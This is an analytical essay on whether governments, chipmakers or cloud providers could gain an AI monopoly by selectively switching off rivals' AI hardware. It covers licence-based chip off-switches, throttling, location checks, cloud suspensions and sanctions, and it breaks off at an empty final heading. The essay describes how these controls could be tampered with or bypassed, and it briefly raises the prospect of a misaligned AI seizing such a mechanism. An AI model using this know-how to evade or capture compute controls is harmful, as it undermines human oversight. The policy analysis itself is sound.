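# Switching off rivals' AI hardware as a route to monopoly

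## The argument and its terms

Modern artificial intelligence runs on specialised chips in large data centres, and several parties other than the AI developer can stop those chips from working. Researchers and governments mostly discuss this power as a safety measure for halting a dangerous system or a reckless company. But a government, AI developer or chipmaker that could switch off everyone else's AI hardware while keeping its own running might also gain a monopoly on the most capable AI, without taking over any other company.

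Suppose that five developers of similar strength lead the field. An AI system disables a regional power grid, and nobody can yet tell whose model did it. Within a day, the government issues an order, or someone sends a signal to the chips, and four of the five developers can no longer use their hardware. The fifth keeps running because officials want its models for the repair work. Nobody has raided an office or replaced a board, and the four stopped companies still own their buildings, chips and models and employ their staff. But for as long as the order stands, only the fifth company can train or run models.

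### Chips, clusters and the parties in between

The hardware at issue is a small part of the world's computers. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, cites NVIDIA's H100 as an example, a chip that cost around $30,000 in mid-2025, needs the power and cooling of a data centre, and does AI work tens to thousands of times faster than an ordinary processor. Sastry, Heim and colleagues estimated in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that such chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022. An order aimed at them could therefore cripple an AI company without affecting phones and laptops.

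A single chip is far too weak to build a leading model, so developers network thousands of chips into a cluster that works on one job as if it were a single machine. People in the field call the processing capacity of this hardware "compute".

Developers use compute to train models and to run them. In training, software repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers using an enormous body of data. When the model is run, also called inference or deployment, those numbers stay fixed while many copies answer questions, write code or carry out tasks. A developer that loses only its training cluster can keep selling its existing model while rivals build better ones. Losing all its compute is much worse, because revenue stops the same day, as does any help its models were giving its researchers. Running a few copies of a finished model takes much less hardware than training it did, so a shutdown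 that misses a small share of a company's chips might end its training but leave it with a working model. That company could still have "frontier capability", which means the ability to train *or* run models at or near the best level reached anywhere at the time.

Several parties stand between the developer and its compute. The chip's designer writes the low-level software that the chip needs to start up, and could build in further controls. The market for AI chip design is concentrated, and Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, puts NVIDIA's share at between 70% and 95%. Many developers rent their clusters from a cloud company, which can suspend an account. An electricity supplier can cut off a site. A government can give orders to any of these parties, or to the developer directly.

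Hardware gets this attention because it is physical. Sastry and colleagues call compute "excludable", meaning that one can deny people access to chips, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to take back.

### What counts as denial

In compute denial, one party stops another from using its compute but does not gain the use of it. Selective denial targets some parties while the party ordering it, or those it favours, keep their own compute running. Seizure means taking possession or operational control of someone else's compute, models or company. In the five-developer case, the government practises selective denial. If it had sent its own engineers to run the four companies' clusters, that would have been seizure.

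A general halt is a shutdown that applies to every developer above some threshold, including whoever orders it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes the technical groundwork for a similar measure, a coordinated halt on dangerous AI development and deployment. In principle, a general halt creates no monopoly, because no developer above the threshold keeps operating.

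Equal treatment can have unequal effects. The AI Futures Project's scenario "AI 2040: Plan A", published in July 2026, would eventually give the United States and China the ability to halt AI chips. Either could cripple the other's compute, but would lose its own as well. In the comments under *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, its writer imagines China deciding that its economy depends less on these chips than America's does. China could then gain a relative advantage by triggering the mutual shutdown. Companies could presumably differ in the same way, since a conglomerate with other sources of income can survive a halt that would bankrupt a firm that sells only AI. This is still a general halt by the definition above, and nobody has sole use of frontier AI while it lasts. The danger is that some competitors may be insolvent by the time the chips are switched back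 on.

Two questions settle most other doubtful cases. Does someone else's decision stop the developer from using compute that it could otherwise be using now? And does whoever made that decision get to use the compute?

An export ban on future chips fails the first test, since the buyer's existing machines keep working, but its effect becomes more like denial over time. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives a doubling time of about six months for the compute used to train frontier systems. If that pace held, a developer whose chip stock was frozen at a level equal to its rivals' today would have roughly a quarter of what a frontier run needs after one year and a sixteenth after two. This assumes that chip stocks and training runs grow together, which is only roughly true. The ban weakens a rival over years, and the rival can anticipate the effect.

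A price counts as denial if a supplier sets it for one customer alone, at a level that customer cannot pay, but a price rise that applies equally to every customer does not.

A cloud contract that lapses is harder to classify. A provider that declines to renew takes away nothing the developer owns, but a developer that needs tens of thousands of networked chips may find no other supplier with that many free. The lapse then stops its work as surely as an order would. It is sensible to count a lapse as compute denial when the developer cannot find equivalent compute in time to keep its place at the frontier.

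If a court orders the recall of one model, the developer can still use its compute. It can load an older model onto the same chips that afternoon, or later train a new one. Customers may notice little difference between a recall and a hardware shutdown, since most only ever had access to the model.

Suppose a government shuts down four developers and, months later, forces them to sell their idle chips to the fifth. This is denial followed by seizure. Even without compulsion, the owners might sell at a poor price, because idle chips still cost money to finance and lose value every month. The two powers are therefore hard to separate cleanly, since denial can be a cheap way to prepare a takeover as well as a substitute for one.

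### Four premises and a conclusion

The argument runs as follows.

1. A power to switch off other people's AI hardware is easier to obtain than a power to seize that hardware or the companies that own it.
2. Whoever holds the power can use it selectively.
3. Selective use leaves one holder of frontier capability.
4. The resulting lead lasts.

Therefore a party too weak to take over its rivals could still gain a lasting monopoly on frontier AI by switching them off.

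"Easier" in the first premise covers persuading a legislature to grant the power, building the equipment, and using it without provoking resistance. A mechanism can be easy in one of these respects and hard in another. Ansari rates mechanisms by readiness and finds that cloud companies can suspend customers today and that export controls already operate, while off-switches inside chips still need research and development. Remote disablement faces greater political obstacles than technical ones, since Ansari expects many states to refuse it. None of these ratings compares denial with seizure, so they support the premise only in part. The premise would be false if getting a working off-switch required the same control over companies, courts and police as a takeover. For example, a chip designer might refuse to install an off-switch until the government threatened to nationalise the company.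 The government would then gain the power to switch off chips only because it already had the power to seize the company.

A shutdown cannot be selective if stopping one developer's chips stops everyone's, or if several independent parties must approve each shutdown and will not approve one that spares a competitor. Proposals for shared control exist, but according to Ansari nobody has designed them in detail.

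Whether one holder remains depends mostly on reach, the share of rivals' running compute that the order or signal can disable. The United States and China together control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). An American off-switch that reached every machine in America but none in China could therefore leave a serious competitor running. Sparing two domestic developers instead of one would also leave a competitor. In both cases the premise that only one holder remains is false, though the people whose machines were switched off would still be worse off.

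The stopped developers keep their trained models and their staff's knowledge, so if the order is lifted after three weeks, they resume close to where they left off. The fourth premise holds only if the shutdown is long, or if a fifth developer pulls so far ahead during a short one that the others cannot catch up.

The last three premises together support the claim that selective denial *could* produce a monopoly. Only the first is a reason to consider it separately from the older fear of somebody seizing the leading AI companies. If the first were false and the others true, switching rivals off would be one more difficult way to gain a monopoly, and a guard against takeover would probably guard against it too. If the third were false and the others true, the holder would have a means of coercion and fewer competitors, which would be bad but would be a different problem with different remedies.

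A crisis makes it easier to gain a monopoly by switching off rivals' AI hardware. The power to do so becomes easier to get, because officials who would never ask to own an AI company may well ask to stop one. A crisis also provides reasons for exemptions, since some companies' models have to keep hospitals or cyber defences running. The developers who are stopped have no time to find other compute, and the end date is unclear because "until it is safe" can mean almost anything. Published proposals also provide for emergencies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ramiah et al., 2025) suggests that chips should periodically request licence extensions, which would normally be granted automatically but which the authorities could refuse in high-risk situations. The paper calls this a "controllable pause button". Such a button is most defensible in an emergency, when outsiders are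 least able to check why it was used to stop one company and not another.

### Who has raised the worry

Sastry and colleagues published both the proposal and the warning in February 2024. They described chips that would slow down or stop unless a regulator periodically renewed the signed digital certificate they carried. They were interested in this as a way to enforce export controls after the sale, but called it and related mechanisms "highly speculative". The risks they listed included the "potential for the abuse of power". They warned that malicious actors, or even an AI system no longer acting as its developers intended, might gain control of the mechanism and disable computing infrastructure. This matters to the first premise because a party could obtain an off-switch by stealing it, without any political support. They concluded that remote enforcement might be justified only where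 the expected harm from AI was extremely high, and then only for a narrow set of uses.

Their broader warning was that centralising more control over AI compute in government would tempt powerful actors, including corporations, to use the state for their own ends. They did not connect this to their fear of monopoly, which was about a different idea, a single international AI laboratory modelled on CERN that an oppressive government might capture.

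Later writers have mostly developed one side of the argument or the other. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* objects that such controls would let chip designers, manufacturers or the US government determine how others use advanced chips, and expects them to harm new competitors. O'Gara and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, list government misuse among the risks of centralised power. Kellerman goes further, arguing that tracking and remotely disabling chips would be "an enormous transfer of power to one actor", the United States, which in wartime could plausibly direct its companies to switch off chips abroad. Ansari, writing as an engineer, calls the authority to disable chips remotely a "single point of geopolitical leverage". NVIDIA also opposes kill switches, arguing that they create single points of failure. The company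 has an obvious commercial interest in saying so, and its objection is about security and doesn't mention a monopoly in AI.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* makes a serious case on the other side, defending Plan A as a way to *spread* power. The essay argues that if nobody intervenes, the present race will probably end with one company or its government on top. A plan that lets either superpower halt the chips, caps everyone's capabilities at a slowly rising level and shares out the research might instead leave ten to fifteen companies in three to five countries at about the same level. This is a strong reply to the claim that off-switches always concentrate power, but it depends heavily on the rest of the plan. The essay concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power and drop the parts that spread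 it.

Few writers explicitly argue that switching off rivals' hardware could achieve the same result as seizing it, and more easily. Belfield (2025) comes close in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He considers selling the most advanced chips first, and perhaps one day exclusively, to a joint project led by the United States and its allies. Private developers would lose access to the hardware for large training runs without being legally banned from them. Belfield says this would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". But he proposes restricting the supply of future chips, and he treats the concentration of power as a drawback. His reasoning extends easily to machines that are already running and to an actor who wants a monopoly, but few people seem to have written that argument down. The first premise therefore has the least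 support of the four, since hardly anyone has tried to defend or refute it.

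## Off-switches built into AI chips

The first premise would be easiest to defend if the off-switch were inside the chip. Whoever controlled it could stop machines in countries where they have no legal authority, without entering a data centre or persuading a cloud company to close an account. There is no public evidence that any AI chip on the market has such a switch. But engineers have published several designs, and small technical choices in them determine who could stop a chip and whether they could stop one company's chips without stopping everyone's.

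### How an offline licence works

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) sketched an early version, in which a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip would block the chip if it lacked valid firmware (the built-in software that starts it up) or an up-to-date operating licence. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out the simplest form that he thought companies could deploy quickly.

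Petrie's licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and sets how many clock cycles (ticks of its internal clock) the chip may run. A regulator signs the file with a secret private key. The chip holds the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them, so an owner who reads it cannot use it to forge a licence.

1. When the chip starts up, it searches its memory for a licence that names it, has a higher serial number than any licence it has used before, and carries the regulator's signature.
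2. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no computing.
3. If it finds one, it records the serial number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the permitted cycles to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and searches for another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. An H100 running at a realistic 1.7 billion cycles a second would use these up in just under seven days of continuous work. The licence is called "offline" because the chip does not need an internet connection. The owner can collect the chips' identity numbers, email them to the regulator and load the signed files it sends back.

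A chip could slow down rather than stop when its licence lapses. Ansari describes a design from RAND, an American research organisation, that cuts the chip's performance to 1% of normal. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would do the work of 1,000, and a three-month training run would take about 25 years. The owner could still copy its files and perhaps serve a few customers. The RAND researchers compared their scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of their Intel chips. Licence locks are therefore already a normal commercial feature, but it would be new to restrict nearly all of a chip's performance this way and give a government control of the licences.

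### A switch that nobody has to press

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes chips that stop working unless someone keeps renewing their permission to run. Engineers call this a deadman's switch, like the control on a train that applies the brakes when the driver lets go. The paper explains that this design works without an "off" signal, which nobody can reliably send to a chip that is in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection.

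This choice has political consequences, although the reason for it is technical. Pressing a button means giving an order on a particular date, which the target can challenge. With a licence, an official can deny compute by leaving an application in the queue. Petrie notes that a regulator could withdraw the use of chips "simply by not re-issuing new licenses". The applicant might not know for days whether the cause was a refusal, a backlog or a broken server.

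All this makes the power easy to use but harder to obtain, because every owner must first accept machines that stop working unless their permission is regularly renewed. Owners would notice a licence system from the first renewal, whereas a hidden off-switch could in theory go unnoticed for years.

Requiring more signatures on each licence doesn't solve the problem. Petrie suggests that several regulators might have to sign, to protect against theft of a key. But if six out of nine must sign, any four can stop a chip by withholding their signatures.

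### Firmware locks and locks in the circuits

In the firmware design, the chip's manufacturer signs firmware that contains the regulator's public key, so both parties have power over the chip. The regulator decides which chips get licences, but the manufacturer can change the rules for all of them by releasing new firmware with a different regulator's key or no licence check. Petrie thinks chipmakers should probably not decide on licences, because they might approve too many to avoid bad publicity. In a struggle for monopoly, the temptation to refuse licences would matter more, because a chipmaker that owned part of an AI developer would profit from refusing them to that developer's rivals.

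Petrie's later design moves the lock from the firmware into the circuits. Each chip would contain thousands of "security blocks" of fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would add up to less than 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. Each block controls a small but necessary operation, such as sending data left or right. When a block's allowance runs out, its operation stops, and the resulting errors ruin the computation. To use the chip without permission, someone would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

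Each block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to whoever authorises the chip. The authoriser returns a licence that works only for that number, so owners cannot save up licences in advance. The manufacturer builds the public key into the circuit, where no firmware update can replace it, so the holder of the matching private key keeps the power to license the chip for its whole working life. A legislature that regretted its choice of authoriser could order it to hand over the key, but could not reprogram the chips. Petrie leaves open who the authoriser should be, and mentions domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement as options.

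Either lock could be used against a single company. A firmware licence names a particular chip, so a regulator that knows who owns which chips can refuse to license one company's chips. With the embedded blocks, requests would probably come through the owner, and the authoriser could decline to answer them. Petrie also imagines licences that permit only particular models or approved tasks. An authority could then let a company keep serving hospitals but stop it from training new models.

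This is good evidence for the second premise. Selectivity is hard to remove from a licence system, because a licence that worked on every chip would let one approved owner unlock everyone else's chips. The designers tied licences to particular chips for security, but this would also let an authority keep a favoured owner's chips running while switching off others.

### How quickly a refusal takes effect

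The four companies in the opening example lost their compute within a day, but withholding firmware licences would rarely stop chips that fast. Petrie wants chips to hold several licences in reserve so that ordinary delays do not interrupt work, and owners could try to stockpile more. A regulator might respond by issuing new licences only after seeing proof that a chip had used its old ones.

Memory also limits how quickly a chip can be switched off. The chip needs a tamper-resistant record of the licences it has used, and Petrie guesses that existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for this. If each licence uses up one bit, a chip with 100 bits and a five-year life needs licences that last 18 days on average. A company that is refused a renewal could therefore have more than two weeks to go to court, rent other machines or finish a training run. Petrie also offers a more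 complicated design without this limit, in which the chip requests fresh authorisation each time it starts up.

The embedded design would be quicker. Petrie assumes two licences per block per day in one calculation, and elsewhere he suggests making them valid for days so that a network failure does not stop legitimate users. The allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip loses power, and in the basic firmware version a power cut wipes out whatever remains of the licence in use. An authority that could cut a site's electricity for a minute could therefore make its refusal take effect almost at once, except on chips with a spare firmware licence in memory.

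### Slowing a chip down

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) and their Princeton colleagues propose a gentler method, which would slow an AI model whose intentions are in doubt without shutting down everything else on the chip. It restricts the chip's memory system, for instance by shrinking the cache, a small store of fast memory, or by delaying each read from it.

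In a simulation of NVIDIA's A100 chip, cutting the cache to an eighth of its size slowed prompt processing by up to 80% but barely affected answer generation. An eightfold delay slowed answer generation but barely affected prompt processing. Performance settled at its new level within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond.

The trigger could be a detector on the chip or a signed command from a trusted authority. Someone would have to send the command, and it would have to reach the chip. Ma and Forzani concentrate on the circuits and do not specify who would have the right to send it. They also do not design the command system, which would determine whether an authority could slow only one customer's chips.

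Even without a full shutdown, an 80% cut in compute could knock a company out of the frontier. If the compute behind frontier models doubles every six months, as Ansari reports, a developer reduced to a fifth of its compute is about 14 months behind. This assumes that training slows as much as the tasks in the simulation, all of which involved running finished models. Training depends heavily on the same kind of large matrix calculations as prompt processing, so a similar effect is plausible but untested. A slowed company would also find it harder than one shut down completely to convince a court or the public that someone had done it deliberately. Since software can't detect the mechanism, the company's own engineers might at first suspect a fault.

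### Chips already in use

The most obvious objection to the whole idea is that the chips AI companies use today have none of these mechanisms. Ansari rates off-switches as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop controls in the chip itself, and that the controls would take another four years to spread widely enough. On that estimate, work that began in January 2027 would produce wide coverage between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

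Four years for the off-switches to spread is roughly what one would expect from the growth of the chip stock. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every ten months. If every new chip had an off-switch from a certain day and nobody retired an old one, half of all computing power would have the switch after ten months, seven-eighths after 30 months and about 96% after four years. The old chips would still work, but they would be a small and shrinking part of the total. They could matter more if one rival had bought a large share of them.

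Firmware could greatly shorten the wait. NVIDIA's documentation suggests that the H100 already has the security features that Petrie's first design needs. In April 2024, he estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, and that in the best case the firmware could be deployed to new and already-sold chips within a year. Two years later, Ansari found no working prototype. Nobody has reported a new technical obstacle, so the most likely explanation is that no government demanded a prototype and NVIDIA did not want one.

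The owners of chips already sold would also have to install the update. A government could compel them, or make the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future exports. A developer that expected to be refused licences later would have good reason to refuse the update. Anyone hoping to use firmware against rivals would first have to force or pressure them into accepting it, which weakens the claim that this power is easy to get.

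### Tampering, and who would try it

Owners could also tamper with their chips. Petrie accepts that physical attacks could defeat the firmware version, though they might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. He designed the embedded version mainly to withstand a secret project with a budget of around $1 billion, and considers withstanding an openly hostile state a more ambitious goal. Ansari describes a single supervising processor in a sealed enclosure, which could permanently disable the chip if it detected an intrusion. A single processor would be easier to protect physically, but one successful attack on it might be enough to defeat the off-switch.

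How much protection an off-switch needs depends on who owns the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara et al.) distinguishes attackers who are very afraid of discovery from those who do not care about it. A large American AI company is presumably in the first group, because its directors could face prosecution and its customers could leave. A fairly crude off-switch would therefore probably work on the four companies in the opening example. It would be more likely to fail against a hostile government, the kind of opponent many of these proposals are designed for.

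A company too cautious to tamper with its chips would probably also obey a written order to shut them down, so an off-switch adds little to the power a lawful government already has over companies at home. It adds much more for a government that wants to stop chips abroad, and for someone who could not get such an order, such as a chip designer acting alone or an agency that wants to avoid the courts.

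Copying a licensing key would not give a thief control of rivals' chips unless the thief became the only one able to sign licences. The thief could license chips without the regulator's approval, but the regulator could still issue licences too, so the thief could not withhold them from anyone. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the key in several places, mainly because losing every copy would permanently disable all the chips. A stolen key for sending throttling commands would be more dangerous, since its holder could slow chips down directly.

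### Finding a chip without stopping it

Governments are much closer to requiring location checks than off-switches. In the usual proposal, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a private key that its owner cannot read. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives ten milliseconds after the server sends the message, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Combining measurements from several servers narrows down the chip's location, though slow or indirect internet routes make the result less precise.

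Ansari considers the software version achievable in the near term. He cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

A location check only provides information about where a chip is. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the idea, argues that software for checking locations this way could not slow or disable a chip, and that the chip would keep working normally even after someone moved it. This describes the mechanism correctly, so a regulator that found a chip in the wrong country would still need another way to stop it.

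### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in Congress in May 2025 to catch people smuggling AI chips to China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" within a year of the bill becoming law. The requirement would apply to covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country, and the mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

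The bill's broad definition of a mechanism covers software, firmware, hardware, physical security and "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, who has no legal training, counts about four options and notes that any one would be enough and that the Commerce Department would choose. The department could therefore satisfy the law by sending inspectors to count chips. Rehman complains that periodic visits, unlike random ones, would give smugglers time to prepare.

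The draft bill covers only chips that go abroad. It would add no controls to machines in American data centres, so it would be of little use to anyone trying to switch off American developers' hardware. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, adds that the bill avoids language suggesting mandatory kill switches. It prohibits features that could disable a chip's functions without due process, and puts off more intrusive measures such as throttling until after a feasibility study.

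The bill's best chance of becoming law is to be included in the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress almost always passes. In July, Beijing objected to a move to add it and two other export-control measures to the act (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before Scott's committee the same day. Huang acknowledged that computers containing NVIDIA chips had been smuggled into China, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). Negotiators are due to release the act's final text in December.

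NVIDIA says publicly that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. However, the company accepts optional software that the user controls.

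NVIDIA may have been more accommodating about tracking in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review interview with Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill. Foster said NVIDIA's representatives reacted to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March.

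Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account is not conclusive on its own, but NVIDIA's conduct supports it. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across different sites. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), NVIDIA now says it will require newer cloud companies outside the United States, known as "neoclouds", to use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. This is consistent with NVIDIA's refusal of kill switches, because tracking a chip does not disable it.

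### Does verification lead to disabling?

Opponents of location tracking link it to off-switches, and several proposals do combine the two. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that a chip moved to an unauthorised area could "automatically deactivate or limit its functionality". O'Gara and colleagues discuss using location checks to find diverted chips and deactivate them in countries under export controls. Ansari reports a similar idea called "region locking", in which a chip stops working if nobody can verify where it is.

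Tracking contributes less technology than they suggest, though. Both a location check and a licence need a chip with its own identity and a protected key, but the H100 already seems to have most of what Petrie's firmware licence requires. The chip will not start unless NVIDIA has signed its firmware, and O'Gara and colleagues describe this kind of check as an extreme form of throttling that is already in use. NVIDIA could write a licence check into future firmware whether or not the Chip Security Act passes. If Commerce chose inspections, the Act would contribute no technology.

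Verification would help more with targeting. To stop one company's chips, a regulator has to know which chips the company owns, and an up-to-date register of chip identities and locations would provide much of that information. Verification also gets chip owners used to reporting. NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence as a tool for customers and, within a year, made it compulsory for some of them. Moving from reporting to disabling would need new firmware and probably new legal authority. The ban that CSIS describes would be an obstacle, but it only forbids disabling chips without due process, and a later government could set up a process.

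A region lock would be a poor way to create a monopoly within one country. It restricts chips by location, not owner, and locations estimated from internet delays are too imprecise to distinguish neighbouring data centres. The lock could stop every developer in a country, but if five companies had clusters in the same region, it could not shut down four and leave the fifth running.

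## Cutting off compute without special chips

The chip designs described so far would add a new way to stop a developer's machines, but older ways already exist. A cloud company can close the developer's account, a grid operator can cut off its electricity, and a manufacturer can stop sending updates and spare parts. If any of these works well enough, the first premise does not depend on new hardware. None of the disputes below involved a frontier AI developer, so they are better evidence of how suppliers behave than of how much a developer would lose.

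### Suspending a cloud account

A cloud company owns the machines and runs the software that controls who may use them. It can suspend a customer by changing the permissions on the customer's account. Nobody has to visit the data centre, and the chips stay on and available to other customers. The company can undo the suspension just as easily, unless it has deleted the customer's data or promised the chips to another customer.

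Amazon's suspension of Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, shows how little warning a customer may get. After the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, accused Parler of failing to remove posts that encouraged violence. AWS gave notice on 9 January and cut Parler off during the night of 10 January, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021). Parler claimed to have 15 million user accounts at the time.

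Parler sued the next morning. It argued that the contract gave it 30 days to fix any breach, but the next clause allowed AWS to suspend or terminate the service immediately if Parler broke the rules. Parler did not deny that some posts had broken them. On 21 January the judge refused to order AWS to restore the service. Even if Parler had won, it would have gone ten days without its host.

Parler had meanwhile been looking for another host, but on the day of the ruling it had only a bare-bones website that relied on a Russian-owned service (Rosenblatt, *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back*, 2021). An AI developer would probably find the search harder. Many companies rent out the ordinary servers that a social network needs, but few have tens of thousands of networked AI chips, and those chips are seldom idle. Ben Richardson of CoreWeave, a cloud company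 that specialises in AI, told British MPs that its backlog of unfilled orders had grown from $23 billion to $55 billion in one quarter (House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). In a market like that, a developer that lost its cloud account would face a long wait for new capacity.

A developer cut off from most of its compute might still be able to keep a product running. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, whereas a cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. Serving millions of customers takes many more, but a small cluster would let the developer's own researchers keep using their best model.

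This only works if the developer can still access the model. When Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, Nayara complained that it could not reach its own data and tools despite holding fully paid licences, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). A developer that kept its only copies of a model in a suspended account would still own the model but would lose access to it as well as to the chips. A developer can avoid this by keeping copies elsewhere, which is cheap compared with training.

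The Nayara dispute also shows how quickly a provider can reverse a suspension. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft cut off its email, Teams and other services within days. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, which issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July. Microsoft restored the services on the morning of 30 July, before the hearing (Rediff, 2025). Nayara then dropped the case (Thyagarajan, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*), and the court left it free to return if the problem recurred.

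It isn't clear why Microsoft restored service. The court had not yet ruled, and Microsoft said it was discussing continued service with the EU, according to Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025). India is also a large market, and Nayara owns about 8% of the country's refining capacity. A customer this important to its country may get service back sooner than Parler could.

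Nayara scaled back its refinery at about the same time, but this is weak evidence of what a cloud suspension can do. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cutback to a shortage of fuel storage and shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. A refinery can process oil for a while without email, but an AI developer whose cloud provider suspends its cluster loses the equipment it needs for its main work.

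Providers can also suspend part of a customer's service. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services that one unit of Israel's defence ministry was using. *The Guardian* had reported that the Israeli military was storing recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue.

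Smith added that the company had found supporting evidence in its own business records, including financial statements and internal messages, without looking at the ministry's data. A cloud company can therefore learn a good deal about a customer's use of AI from what the customer buys. It could use that information to find a developer's training cluster and suspend only that, leaving the developer's chatbot online. The public would notice nothing for months, until the developer failed to release a new model.

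### Sanctions that work through suppliers

A government that has authority over a foreign organisation's suppliers can have the organisation cut off, even if it has no authority over the organisation itself. On 6 February 2025, President Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. Khan later lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider, according to an Associated Press report summarised by JusticeInfo.

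Microsoft disputes that it was responsible. In Heise's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*, Smith denies that the company ended or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft said in a statement that it was in contact with the court throughout the process that "resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", but did not say who disconnected him. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told the British MPs in February 2026 that the court had made the decision. When one of them objected that Microsoft had to follow the sanction, Milward answered "We did", then said that the ICC can switch its own users on and off. According to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, which summarises an article in *The Register*, Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy and asked it to correct the record.

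Who changed the settings matters less for the first premise, since both accounts agree that Khan lost his email because of an American sanction. If the ICC disconnected him, the sanction was even more effective than the original report suggested, because the customer enforced it to protect its relationship with the supplier. A developer's cloud provider, investors or customers might respond to a government's displeasure in the same way, and it would be hard to say afterwards who had stopped the developer's work.

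The United States extended its sanctions to the whole court on 9 October 2026. *'Piece by piece'* (Quell, 2026) reported that the sanctions cut the court off from American technology companies, financial services and the use of dollars. American companies have six months to end their business with it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was "crippling its ability to operate against us".

The court had expected this. Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026) reported in September that the court had replaced Microsoft's software with openDesk, a German product, and had paid staff months in advance in case the sanctions disrupted its payroll. The sanctions on the whole court came 20 months after those on Khan, which is long enough for an office to replace its email and word processor. A developer with 20 months' warning could spread its work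 across several clouds or start building its own data centre, but one given as little notice as AWS gave Parler could do neither.

The sanctions may also contain a large exemption. Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026) relays a Dutch newspaper's report that, on the day of the announcement, the US Treasury licensed American companies to keep supplying and maintaining the court's business software, with no end date. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, so the report needs some caution, although it quotes the State Department as saying that sanctions often include such exemptions. If the report is accurate, the court can use American software only for as long as the Treasury permits it. Someone whose chips need an offline licence is in much the same position, except that the court's permission is a legal document and its suppliers enforce it.

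A government could use the same legal tool selectively, by prohibiting cloud companies from serving a whole class of AI developers and then licensing the companies to serve one developer in that class. It would not need to know where any chip was, because the cloud companies already know which customers use which machines.

### Disconnecting the power

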